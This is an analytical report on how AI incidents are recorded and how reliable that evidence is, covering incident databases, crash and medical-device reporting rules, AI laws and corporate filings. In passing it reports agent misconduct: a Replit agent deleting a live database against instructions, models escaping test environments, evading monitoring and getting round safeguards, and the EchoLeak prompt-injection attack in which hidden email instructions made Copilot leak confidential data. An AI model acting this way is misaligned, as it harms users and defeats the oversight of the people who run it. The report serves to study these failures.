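Changes in the scores over time are hard to interpret for the same reason as changes in the counts. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the severity of toxic and malicious content has risen over the past seven years, with fewer incidents rated negligible each year. The content may well have become worse, but reporters may also have lost interest in mild cases once offensive chatbots were no longer new. Only one incident in the tracker scores above negligible for direct environmental damage, probably in large part because the database focuses on events, while a data centre uses water and electricity all year.

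Some researchers fill gaps in the articles by assuming the worst. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) classified 499 incidents from the AIID and AIAAIC. In one, a chatbot persuaded its user to have a dog put down. The researchers couldn't tell whether this had been the right decision, so they treated it as a mistake that had caused serious harm. Assuming the worst is reasonable for someone designing safeguards, but it raises apparent severity most in the cases with the least information.

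### What it takes to establish a cause

The same entry can be strong evidence for one claim about causes and almost none for another. In wrongful arrests, for example, a false facial recognition match can lead a witness to pick out the same innocent person.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A failure can happen this way | A false match can mislead a witness | One well-documented case, or a realistic experiment |
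| It did happen this way in a particular case | A false match misled the witness who picked out Robert Dillon | Records of that case, and grounds for thinking that the arrest would not have happened otherwise |
| This is the usual way | Most wrongful arrests after false matches involve a misled witness | The causes of a representative set of cases, or a reliable correction for the missing ones |

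In at least seven of the 14 cases on the ACLU's list, a witness chose the same person as the software. These cases are ample evidence that the failure can happen this way, but they don't show how common the pattern is among all such arrests, because cases with a line-up may be easier or harder for lawyers to discover than cases without one.

Causation can also be hard to establish in individual cases because, as Paeth and colleagues point out, nobody can observe whether a harm would have happened without the AI system. This hardly matters when a driverless car hits a parked van, but when someone who was already suicidal dies after months of talking to a chatbot, even a complete record of the conversations may not show whether the person would have died without it.

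### What the articles leave out

News articles seldom state which version of a system was running or how its owner had configured it, and they rarely include logs or full transcripts. Reporters usually can't get this information, and most readers wouldn't want it. When Worth and colleagues tried to trace the systems behind 100 AIID incidents, they often couldn't identify even the underlying model.

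Crashes with different causes can look alike in press reports. Paeth and colleagues mention one case in which a Tesla braked unexpectedly on a highway and another that involved a misidentified stop sign. An engineer would treat these as separate faults, but many reports contain nothing that would distinguish them. Some of the missing facts are in company files. Others were never logged, or someone destroyed the logs, so a law that forced companies to report would still leave gaps.

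One classification scheme that researchers have applied to the AIID marks each technical cause as "known" or "potential", so analysts can exclude the guesses or count them separately.

The AIID has also tried to get the facts from the companies involved. Since early 2023, its editors have tagged public responses from the developers and deployers of the systems. *From Incidents to Insights*, which used data up to March 2025, found that only 5.8% of new incidents since the tagging began had a response. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but only five were official statements that met the database's definition. Many of the rest recorded the reactions of victims and legislators, or a spokesperson's answer to a journalist.

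Even the five official statements lacked the detail an engineer would need. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist messages within a day of its launch, a vice president published a blog post titled *Learning from Tay's introduction*. The company promised to keep improving the technology, but other developers could have learned little from the post about how to prevent the same failure.

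### The Uber crash

The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car shows how much more an official investigation can reveal than a short news item. On 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) recounts the investigators' finding that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the crash. A short news item might reasonably have reported that the car failed to detect her.

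| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds before impact | The system detected Herzberg. It then switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and "other", and could not use her earlier movements to predict her path after each switch |
| 1.5 seconds before | It treated her as a stationary object and changed course slightly |
| 1.2 seconds before | It recognised an emergency, but a function meant to prevent needless braking delayed any response by a second |
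| 0.2 seconds before | An alarm alerted the operator. The system did not brake hard, because Uber had left imminent collisions to the operator |
| 0.7 seconds after | The operator braked |

An engineer can use times this exact to calculate whether the car would have missed Herzberg if it had braked as soon as it detected the emergency. The police estimated that she needed to walk another 2.1 feet to be safe.

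Investigators also found that the operator had looked away from the road 23 times in the last three minutes, and records indicate that her phone was streaming a television show. Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one five months earlier, and had no routine way of checking whether operators were paying attention. It had no formal safety plan for its test programme, and the car's built-in emergency braking was off whenever Uber's system was driving.

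Macrae analysed 48 documents, of which 23 were press reports, 18 came from the National Transportation Safety Board (the federal accident investigator) and seven came from Uber. Some of the press reports drew on company insiders and raised matters that the official investigation had not explored, such as claims that operators felt pressure to drive as many miles as possible. *From Incidents to Insights* counts 24 sources of risk in Macrae's analysis, from software design to weak regulation.

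Public evidence on a single AI failure is rarely much better than this, but it can't show which of the 24 are common. Macrae calls the resulting framework provisional, partly because it rests on one accident. Most incidents have no comparable investigation, so nobody can check how many other cars had the same faults.

### Harm to children: 1,331 incidents

Larger studies can cover many more cases, but in much less depth. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, collected 1,331 incidents in which AI harmed, or could plausibly have harmed, someone under 18: 1,143 from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. Two team members classified the incidents separately, then discussed their disagreements. They assigned each incident one primary failure, the one most directly linked to the harm.

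| Type of failure | Main examples | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment, organisation and context | Use that broke the norms of its setting (398), failure to follow rules (227), over-reliance or misleadingly human design (146) | 779 | 59% |
| Misuse | Malicious use (228) | 297 | 22% |
| Model behaviour and technical faults | General unreliability (128), invented content (47) | 196 | 15% |
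| Privacy and data handling | Mostly leaks of private information | 59 | 4% |

The researchers conclude that testing models can't by itself protect children. This conclusion holds however selective the press has been, because it requires only some reliable cases that such tests would have missed. For example, a test that examines a chatbot's replies one at a time can miss a dependence that builds over weeks.

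The cases also show that AI can harm children who never use it. In 2023, students at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to make fake nude pictures of female classmates. The girls had not used the app, so age checks and filters on their own accounts could not have protected them.

The paper also makes the stronger claim that harm to children is "overwhelmingly" a matter of how people deploy and use AI, not of faults in the models. The evidence for this in the table is that deployment failures outnumber technical ones, but only by about four to one. If deployment failures were four times as likely to enter a database, which is quite possible, the two kinds would be equally common in reality. A reporter can easily see that a chatbot has appeared in an app used by many 13-year-olds, whereas a tutoring program that makes mistakes in algebra is unlikely to become a story.

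The classifications are also uncertain. On a sample of 150 incidents, agreement between the two coders was 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the type of failure, where 1 is perfect. By the usual convention, researchers should draw firm conclusions only above 0.80. For judgements about whether to assume the worst, a related measure of agreement was 0.58. The coders had most trouble separating broken norms from broken rules, and improper from malicious use. Each of these pairs falls within a single row of the table, so confusing them wouldn't change the row totals.

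Each incident is assigned only one primary failure, so classifying it differently would move it to another row. The researchers classified the crisps incident as a technical fault, although they attribute its severity to the lack of a human check before armed police arrived. They classified the case of Snapchat's chatbot, which had discussed unsuitable topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds, as a deployment failure, although someone else might have blamed the model.

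The apparent rise of deployment failures is weaker evidence still. Recorded failures involving AI use that broke the norms of its setting peaked in 2024 and 2025, but the OECD's monitor supplied 86% of the incidents, and the OECD changed the monitor's selection method in November 2024, during that peak.

The paper's ranking of harms has similar limits. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation account for 447 incidents, a third of the total, and addiction and compulsive use for 79. The researchers warn against concluding that sexualisation outweighs dependence, which develops in private. They are right to be cautious, but a reader who saw only the chart could miss the warning.

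Li and colleagues' results suggest that the most common cause depends heavily on the sample and the classification rules. They recorded malicious use in 198 of their 499 incidents (40%), compared with 17% in the study of children. But they looked only at generative AI, left out the OECD's monitor and could record several failures per incident. An earlier analysis of 639 reports on all kinds of AI found that most harms were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI, which is plausible given the spread of deepfakes. Differences in press coverage or classification could also have contributed, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that they often had too little information to infer causes.

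### Attempts to get better evidence

The lack of detail is more serious for AI agents, which carry out tasks by using tools such as web browsers and company databases, because a failure may depend on a long series of actions. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose that incident reports give the exact version of the system, its settings, the tools it could use, and a log of its activity from which the company has removed private information. Companies would keep the full logs for investigators and, after serious incidents, let them rerun the same version under the same conditions.

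Ezell and colleagues illustrate the need for more detailed information with EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data. Public advisories explained the attack, but Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell from them whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden instructions from the user's own or had distinguished them and followed them anyway. Without knowing that, outsiders can't easily judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

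Even with logs, investigators could not answer every question. A model's written reasoning, for example, doesn't always reflect how it arrived at an action. Logs may also be deleted before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its policies. It might therefore have already deleted the logs of an ordinary failure that came to light after two months.

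*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) contains 487 records of agent failures and weaknesses, collected from press reports, security advisories, court papers and other sources. Each record has a supporting quotation and separate fields for who acted, how the case became public and whether anyone suffered actual harm. The registry classes EchoLeak as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. It classes as actual harm a July 2025 incident in which a Replit coding agent reportedly deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing.

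Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, 81 (24%) involved actual harm, and the share rose steeply with the agent's independence. These figures could be seriously misread without separating "field events", which are attacks or accidents that happened in real use, from weaknesses that researchers reported or demonstrated. The table combines figures from the registry to show why.

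| Independence of the agent | Records | With actual harm | Field events | Field events with actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 (8%) | 7 | 6 |
| Needs approval for important actions | 25 | 2 (8%) | 2 | 2 |
| Partly autonomous | 169 | 40 (24%) | 52 | 40 |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 (54%) | 33 | 30 |

Most records about assistants come from security researchers, who usually report a weakness before anyone exploits it. Partly for that reason, fully autonomous agents seem more than six times as harmful as assistants. Among field events, nearly all records involve actual harm for both groups. Autonomy may still make agents more dangerous, but we can't tell from these records. The 24% also depends on which sources are included, and would be 31% without the largest source and 40% without the ten largest.

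The registry still lacks most of the information Ezell and colleagues ask for, because its sources don't contain it. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources have no information on how any safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's tool access is blank in every record. A second person checked all the classifications but could see the first person's choices, so there is no independent measure of agreement. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in which failures the registry includes.

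The registry is useful for finding gaps in safety tests. InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 tests, consists entirely of attacks with hidden instructions. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, including one in which a database was deleted. A developer who relied on InjecAgent alone would never test for such failures, and a few real cases are enough to show that this would be a mistake.

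### Comparing cases and following the response

Comparing similar incidents can narrow down the possible causes. By March 2025, the AIID had 41 incidents involving Tesla crashes, some of them into parked emergency vehicles. An article about one such crash in California described it as the third reported case of its kind and raised the question of why Tesla could offer an unfinished system to the public. If different drivers hit the same kind of obstacle while using the same software, the software becomes a more likely cause. To be confident, an investigator would also need to know how often drivers without the software hit parked emergency vehicles, but an AI incident database doesn't cover those crashes.

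Press reports are a much better source on what happens after an incident, because much of the reaction is public. *From Incidents to Insights* therefore uses the AIID's 962 incidents to study how companies, victims and lawmakers respond.

Their most detailed example began in 2023, when parents and staff at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, learned that students had circulated fake nude pictures of female classmates. The AIID's reports are detailed enough to trace the dispute from one parent's letter to other parents, through meetings with the school and a police investigation, to Congress. The police recovered no images. One of the girls, aged 14, started a charity and campaigned with her mother for a new law. New Jersey committed to drafting one, and two members of Congress reintroduced a federal bill. The reports give little information about which app the students used or how it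 worked.

The researchers also compared two incidents for which Microsoft was responsible. After Tay offended its users, the company published a blog post, but when another of its systems harmed an organisation, it opened a formal inquiry within a month. The researchers suggest that organisations have more power than individual users to obtain a serious response. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the two incidents differed in other ways, and the researchers call the evidence tentative.

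The researchers also infer that having an identifiable culprit doesn't make a response more likely, but this finding is less secure. Their evidence is that incidents in which one known company had both developed and deployed the system made up 45% of the database but only 33% of the incidents with a tagged response, while those with no known developer or deployer made up 9.4% of the database and 29% of the incidents with a response. But an unknown deepfake maker can't issue an official statement, so the tagged responses in those cases came from victims, campaigners and politicians. The figures are better evidence that anonymous deepfakes provoke public demands for action than that known companies stay silent.

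They also found just one tagged response, from Detroit's police, among incidents in which government bodies had harmed the public with systems from known developers. Several of these incidents involved wrongful arrests, and the researchers found the lack of debate worrying. It may mean the public has come to accept such harms. But a police force may also have answered its critics at a council meeting no reporter attended, or in an article nobody submitted to the AIID.

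## Mandatory reporting and companies' own records

A press-based database holds only what somebody chose to publish. A reporting law makes some reports compulsory, so a crash that no newspaper would cover should still reach a regulator. The law defines which events count, names who must report them, sets a deadline and usually provides for a penalty. Some rules also require exposure figures, such as the miles that test vehicles drive in California.

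A mandatory reporting law still leaves gaps. Companies don't have to report harm below the law's threshold, and they can't report harm they haven't noticed. When they do report, they have reason to describe the event in their own favour, because a report can lead to an investigation or a recall. The regulator may also keep the reports secret, so that outside researchers can't use them.

### The American crash-reporting order

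The national crash counts for driverless cars come from a Standing General Order that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, issued in 2021. In May 2026 the order named 106 manufacturers and operators, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving within set conditions, as in a robotaxi, and Level 2 systems, which steer and control speed but require the driver to keep watching the road.

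| What happened | Automated driving | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needed towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage | Report the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle hit something, or no other vehicle was involved | No report |

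The system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash, a window that includes cases in which it handed control back to the driver just before impact. The raw totals for the two technologies are not comparable because the reporting thresholds differ, and a Level 2 car can be towed after a crash without anyone having to report it.

A company's time to report starts when it receives notice of a crash from any source, including a lawsuit or a news article, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Some commenters asked for independent verification, but NHTSA declined because it wants reports while the evidence is fresh. That makes sense for a regulator that can follow up, but an analyst who only downloads the file is working partly with allegations, as with court complaints.

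The rules have also changed several times. Walters and Watkins (2023) describe an amendment that added a five-day deadline for less serious crashes and redefined when a system counts as "engaged". Another amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, replaced a one-day deadline with a five-day one and dropped a separate ten-day report (Mayer Brown, 2025).

The 2025 amendment also affects the count. If a car bumps into a stationary robotaxi and does $500 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it. Every company involved in a crash used to have to file its own report, but now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. Both changes reduce filings without making cars safer. They may explain part of the fall in crashes per mile in 2025, but not the near doubling of the crash count.

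Some duplicates remain. NHTSA's official page for the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, explains that each incident has an identifier that links the reports about it. But the identifier can be wrong or absent if a report has a faulty vehicle number, so an analyst still has to look for duplicates that aren't linked.

### How a carmaker learns of a crash

Robotaxis carry many sensors, and their operators usually know about a crash almost at once. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and many can't send crash data to the manufacturer. The manufacturer may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and may not learn that the driver-assistance system was on unless the owner mentions it. According to the National Law Review, when NHTSA first released data from its crash-reporting order, the most common source of reports was data sent automatically by vehicles, which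 skewed the results because not every manufacturer had such data.

Suppose two carmakers each have 1,000 reportable crashes in a year. One receives automatic alerts and learns of 95% of them, while the other relies on complaints and lawsuits and learns of 30%. The first will report 950 crashes and the second 300, so the company with better detection will look about three times as dangerous. The same error makes a famous chatbot look worse than an obscure one, but there the cause is press interest rather than automatic alerts.

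A company can be unaware even of deaths in crashes involving its own system. Consumer Reports (2026) describes federal investigators' findings on two fatal crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system. Ford's cars sent the company data for its own evaluations, but Ford had not designed the system to transmit crash data. Ford learned of a death in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks after the crash, and a month after one in Philadelphia it learned of a death there when the investigators called. In the San Antonio case, Ford's legal duty to report the crash depended on somebody posting about it, much as the crash's inclusion in a press-based database would have.

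Consumer Reports wanted NHTSA to make clear that a manufacturer able to monitor its vehicles has a duty to find and report crashes. NHTSA kept its existing definition of notice, which already covers information from any source. The order therefore requires companies to report the crashes they learn about, but gives them little reason to look for others.

The order doesn't collect fleet sizes or mileage either. When commenters asked for mileage, NHTSA replied that the order is an early-warning mechanism and not a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point at more length. A regulator can use a crash report to decide what to investigate, but ranking companies also requires comparable mileage, roads, weather and crash detection.

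Lin and colleagues also point out that the company running the cars usually has the best mileage data and an interest in the result. Waymo's records made it possible to compare 7.14 million driverless miles with benchmarks for human drivers, which nobody could have done from the public crash file. Outsiders then have to trust the company's figures or find a way to check them. Severe crashes are so rare that a convincing comparison of their rates would need hundreds of millions of miles.

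The public can download the individual reports, which NHTSA updates monthly. But companies can ask the agency to withhold three fields that an engineer would want when working out the cause of a crash: the version of the driving system, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened.

Penalties give companies some reason to be candid. In 2024 NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million because the company's reports on the October 2023 crash left out that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Several authorities were already investigating that crash when the omission was discovered. A misleading report about a minor crash would be much less likely to attract attention, although NHTSA does check police reports, complaints and the news for crashes that companies should have reported.

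### Reports on AI medical devices

The FDA requires medical device manufacturers, importers and the facilities that use the devices to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would probably cause either if they happened again. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, found 943 such reports on AI devices from 2010 to 2023, many of which lacked basic facts.

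| Missing information | AI devices | Devices in general |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 73% | 43% |
| When it happened | 32% | 22% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(The researchers' counts for the second row work out to 65% for AI devices, still much higher than for devices in general.) The location matters especially for AI because a system that works well in one hospital may do badly in another with different patients.

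Two products account for 594 of the 943 reports. One identifies microbes in patients' samples, and the other is a blood glucose monitor that works with a phone app. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% of the reports, but their breakdown suggests a lower figure, since the four most reported product categories account for 82%. Either way, the concentration is weak evidence about safety, because the two leading products may have many users or manufacturers that are unusually careful about reporting.

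The categories are unreliable too. Two reports concerned deaths, but in both the family indicated that the glucose monitor was not to blame. One reported malfunction involved an expired test strip. One reported injury was a heart scan that wrongly came back clear, an error the company later traced to a human analyst. A hospital monitoring platform would rank near the bottom of a table of report counts because it had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

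Some faults can't appear in reports on individual patients. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single prediction is clearly a malfunction, because a patient with an 80% chance of disease may still be healthy. The fault is obvious only to someone who compares all 100 results, which is also how reporters found evidence of bias in COMPAS. Even a conscientious hospital won't capture such a fault on a form for reporting single events.

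A lack of reports is weak evidence of safety. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices the FDA had authorised by August 2024. For 826 of them, the researchers found nothing in the FDA's reports or in safety notices from 18 European countries. Yet those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices later recalled, so about half of the recalled devices would have looked trouble-free to anyone who checked only those records. Some companies may have found the fault in their own tests before it affected a patient, and the researchers' search by product name may have missed some reports.

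Most reports don't describe an injury. *From model failure to system harm*, a review of safety problems with AI in healthcare, cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, of which 16% involved harm and 4% near misses. The review concludes that such reports show AI can contribute to harm but don't give a reliable estimate of how often it does.

### Duties written for AI

Newer laws apply specifically to AI. The European Union's AI Act imposes two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, a legal category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

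Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025. A year later the European Commission gained the power to inspect the models it covers and to fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, to as late as December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already regulate. Under that proposal, Article 73 would have little to apply to until the end of 2027.

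In the United States, California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, take effect at the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes as a first for a state. Depending on their scope, the audits might uncover incidents that a developer failed to report.

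The table sets these duties beside the older ones for cars and medical devices.

| Duty | Who reports | What counts | Deadline | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash order | 106 named manufacturers and operators | Crashes above the thresholds, with the system on | Five days, or the following month for minor crashes | Individual reports, with some fields withheld |
| FDA device rules | Manufacturers, importers and facilities that use the devices | Deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions | For manufacturers, usually 30 days, or five if urgent action is needed | Individual reports, often incomplete |
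| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers, and in some cases deployers, of high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; two for infrastructure disruption or a widespread breach | No right to see reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The same kinds of serious incident | Without undue delay | No right to see reports |
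| California SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harm, certain security breaches, loss of control | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No individual reports |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers of such models with over $500 million in annual revenue | Much the same as in California | 72 hours | No individual reports |

Only the two oldest duties in the table give outsiders case-level data. Mengesha and colleagues note that reports under the two EU articles go to different authorities, which have no mandate to combine or publish them. Researchers could therefore still be relying on press-based databases even if these laws work as intended. The authorities might publish totals, but outsiders would need the individual cases to remove duplicates or check what the totals included.

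### Everyday harms outside the rules

The American state laws focus on disasters. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Most entries in an AI incident database involve far less harm.

Some AI harms can go unrecorded in both mandatory reports and companies' own records. If an investor loses her savings to a deepfake advertisement, the swindler won't report it to an AI regulator, and the company whose software generated the video may never learn of it. Police who arrest the wrong person after a false facial recognition match have no duty to report it under any of the American rules in the table, because the software is not a car, a medical device or one of the most advanced general-purpose models. A lawyer's invented citation injures nobody and disrupts no infrastructure. When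 a teenager spends every evening with a chatbot and gradually loses touch with friends, there may never be a specific event to report.

A death after long conversations with a chatbot could count as a serious incident under Article 55 if the provider accepts that its model contributed, directly or indirectly. But the provider may not know that the user has died, and it has an interest in finding another explanation. The same death would normally fall outside California's SB 53, because a chatbot that responds badly to one user has not caused a catastrophe or escaped its developer's control.

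Credit scoring is high-risk under the AI Act, so if the imaginary bank were European and its faulty model had turned down mostly women or members of an ethnic minority, the bank or its supplier might have had to report a breach of fundamental rights. If the mix-up of two fields had affected applicants at random, they probably wouldn't have had to report it. Either way, somebody at the bank would first have had to discover the error.

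Lower thresholds would bring in more of these harms but add to the work of crash reporting, which NHTSA estimates already takes companies about 19,200 hours a year. The agency dropped minor collisions because, after reviewing thousands of reports, it had found them less likely to be useful than severe ones. That policy is reasonable for finding dangerous defects with a limited staff but bad for estimating how often minor collisions happen, and a single threshold is unlikely to suit both purposes.

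### Near misses and confidential reports

American aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of any accident and of certain serious incidents. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. NASA has no power to punish anyone, and it removes names before sharing what it learns. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional rule violation if the person reported it promptly.

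The two systems fill different gaps. An airliner crash is almost impossible to hide, so the compulsory reports should be nearly complete for the worst events. But a pilot who misheard an instruction and almost entered an occupied runway may be the only person who knows why it happened, and is unlikely to tell someone who could take away their licence.

According to Kumar and colleagues, however, NASA states that the confidential reports can't be used to estimate how often events happen or to establish a stable trend. As with reports of drug side effects, the number of reports can change after a publicised accident or a campaign by a pilots' union. NASA merges multiple reports of the same event, but that corrects only for double counting.

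A similar channel for AI could bring in cases that neither the press nor a regulator would hear of. An analyst at the bank who spotted the swapped fields could describe the error without exposing the employer or risking dismissal. Other banks could then check their own models, since they would only need to know that the fault is possible. The channel would not show how many banks have the fault. To find that out, a regulator would have to require every bank, or a random sample of them, to check.

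NHTSA chose not to require companies to report near misses, because of the extra work involved. A voluntary scheme might avoid this objection, but it would need an operator that companies trusted and that had no part in enforcement.

### What sits in internal logs

AI companies record far more about their systems than any law requires them to report. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents (Mills, 2026). The figure came from unnamed sources, who said it could go much higher.

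"Incident" here meant any case in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as getting round a safeguard, escaping a closed test environment, hijacking a website or trying to evade monitoring. Failed attempts also counted. The cases came from internal tests and real use, and some of the tests were designed to make a model misbehave.

Mills writes that most of the incidents were not known to have caused real-world harm, but doesn't say how many did. Some had consequences outside the companies. OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users and breached an Australian government website, and hundreds of agents had together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Mills gives no basis for estimating how many more such cases there are among the tens of thousands of incidents.

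The public Agent Incident Registry had 487 entries by early September. Twenty thousand internal incidents would be about 41 times as many, but the two collections count different things, so this ratio doesn't mean that the public record misses 98% of agent failures. The registry gives a whole campaign of attacks one entry and requires a published source for every entry. A company's log might contain a thousand near-identical runs of one test.

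As with carmakers and their data connections, companies that test more will also record more incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a closed test environment in 1.5% of certain runs on tasks that it couldn't otherwise complete. At that rate, 10,000 such runs would yield 150 attempts and a million would yield 15,000. A law that made companies publish these totals could discourage testing unless they also published the number and kind of tests.

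With that information, the logs would be better evidence than press reports for some purposes. A log can record an attempt that failed, hurt nobody and had no witness. A company can also divide the number of escapes by the number of test runs, which supplies the denominator missing from the harm rate, but only for test conditions, which may be far from ordinary use.

Much of the material in companies' own records would stay private under the new laws. SB 53, for example, requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to evade monitoring, but not if this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. This exclusion keeps the state from receiving thousands of reports on successful safety tests. It also lets the developer decide, at least at first, which behaviour the test was designed to provoke.

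Companies' internal logs don't record harms that happen outside their systems. OpenAI can search its conversations for signs of suicidal intent, as it did to produce its published estimate, but a transcript won't show whether the user later came to harm. A bank's log would show that a loan was refused, but not whether the refusal was wrong.

### What companies tell investors

In their filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), companies listed in the United States must describe the risks that matter to investors, and they can be sued if they mislead. They have to include a harm to the public only if it could cost them money. *Whose Risks Count?* compared these filings with AI incidents to see which harms meet that test.

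The researchers sorted both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types. For each of 1,901 incidents, they checked whether a company involved had mentioned that type of risk before the incident and whether it mentioned it in its next filing. An incident in which Google's chatbot told a student to die counted as disclosed because Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. Changes to Google's search that cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80% counted as undisclosed because Alphabet's filings mentioned no such risk.

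| Did a filing mention the type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

The gap between kinds of harm is much wider than the overall split suggests. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as wrong answers, crashes and security weaknesses, but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. *Whose Risks Count?* attributes the gap to money. An injured driver can sue Tesla, but readers of a Turkish news site have no obvious claim against Google.

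To see whether chance could explain the gap, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. In the shuffled data, companies had warned in advance of 29% of the harms to society, compared with 1% in the real data. The same pattern appeared within Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft, so differences in filing length between companies don't fully explain it.

The share of incidents whose risk type appeared in no filing fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but much of this drop could reflect longer lists of general warnings. Almost half of the matches that the researchers checked and accepted rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. When a company had already mentioned a risk, it usually left the passage unchanged after an incident (45%) or rewrote it without adding anything about that risk (44%).

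Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases (1.7%), so their filings can't serve as a second list for checking a database, as crash reports can. Differences between companies are also hard to interpret. Tesla had warned of the risk behind 93% of its incidents and Amazon in only 8 of 150 cases, but this comparison is complicated by the fact that crashes threaten a carmaker's whole business, while a single AI failure barely affects a company of Amazon's size.

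*Whose Risks Count?* argues that companies should have to disclose harm to the public as well as harm to investors, or that fines should be large enough to make public harm a financial harm to investors. There is some precedent for disclosure reducing harm, since injuries at American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their financial filings. However, inspectors and workers have already counted the events in a mine's safety record. The study began with incidents from press-based databases, so it can't show how many other incidents the companies knew about and kept out of both their filings and the news.

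## Clinician networks, health records and surveys

A chatbot company can read the conversation in which a user came to believe that a dead relative was sending messages, but it seldom learns whether that user was later admitted to hospital. A psychiatrist who treats the user and sees how ill they are may not know that a chatbot was involved.

Psychological harm is a useful test of what clinicians, health records and surveys can add, because researchers have now studied it with several of these methods. Much of their work concerns "AI psychosis", in which delusions or other psychotic symptoms appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use. Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) explains that the phrase is a media label, not a diagnosis. In the same article, John Torous, a co-author of a paper on the subject, says that what emergency departments and outpatient clinics are seeing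 "seems very different" from the picture in the popular press.

### Four ways to look for cases

A psychiatrist who suspects that a chatbot made a patient's delusions worse could send a spontaneous report to a regulator or registry. Such reports can reveal a new problem quickly, but they have no usable denominator, because nobody knows how many other clinicians saw a similar patient and didn't report it.

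If the psychiatrist belongs to a fixed panel, the organisers ask every member the same question at regular intervals, and members reply even when they have no cases to report. The organisers can then divide the number of cases by the number of members who replied, or by the number of patients those members treat.

Researchers might also find the case by searching health records, if the psychiatrist mentioned the chatbot in the notes. The denominator is then every patient whose notes they searched. A population survey samples the public at random, including people who never see a clinician. It has the broadest denominator, such as all adults in a country, but it relies on people's own accounts of whether a chatbot harmed them.

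### What clinicians told the New York Times

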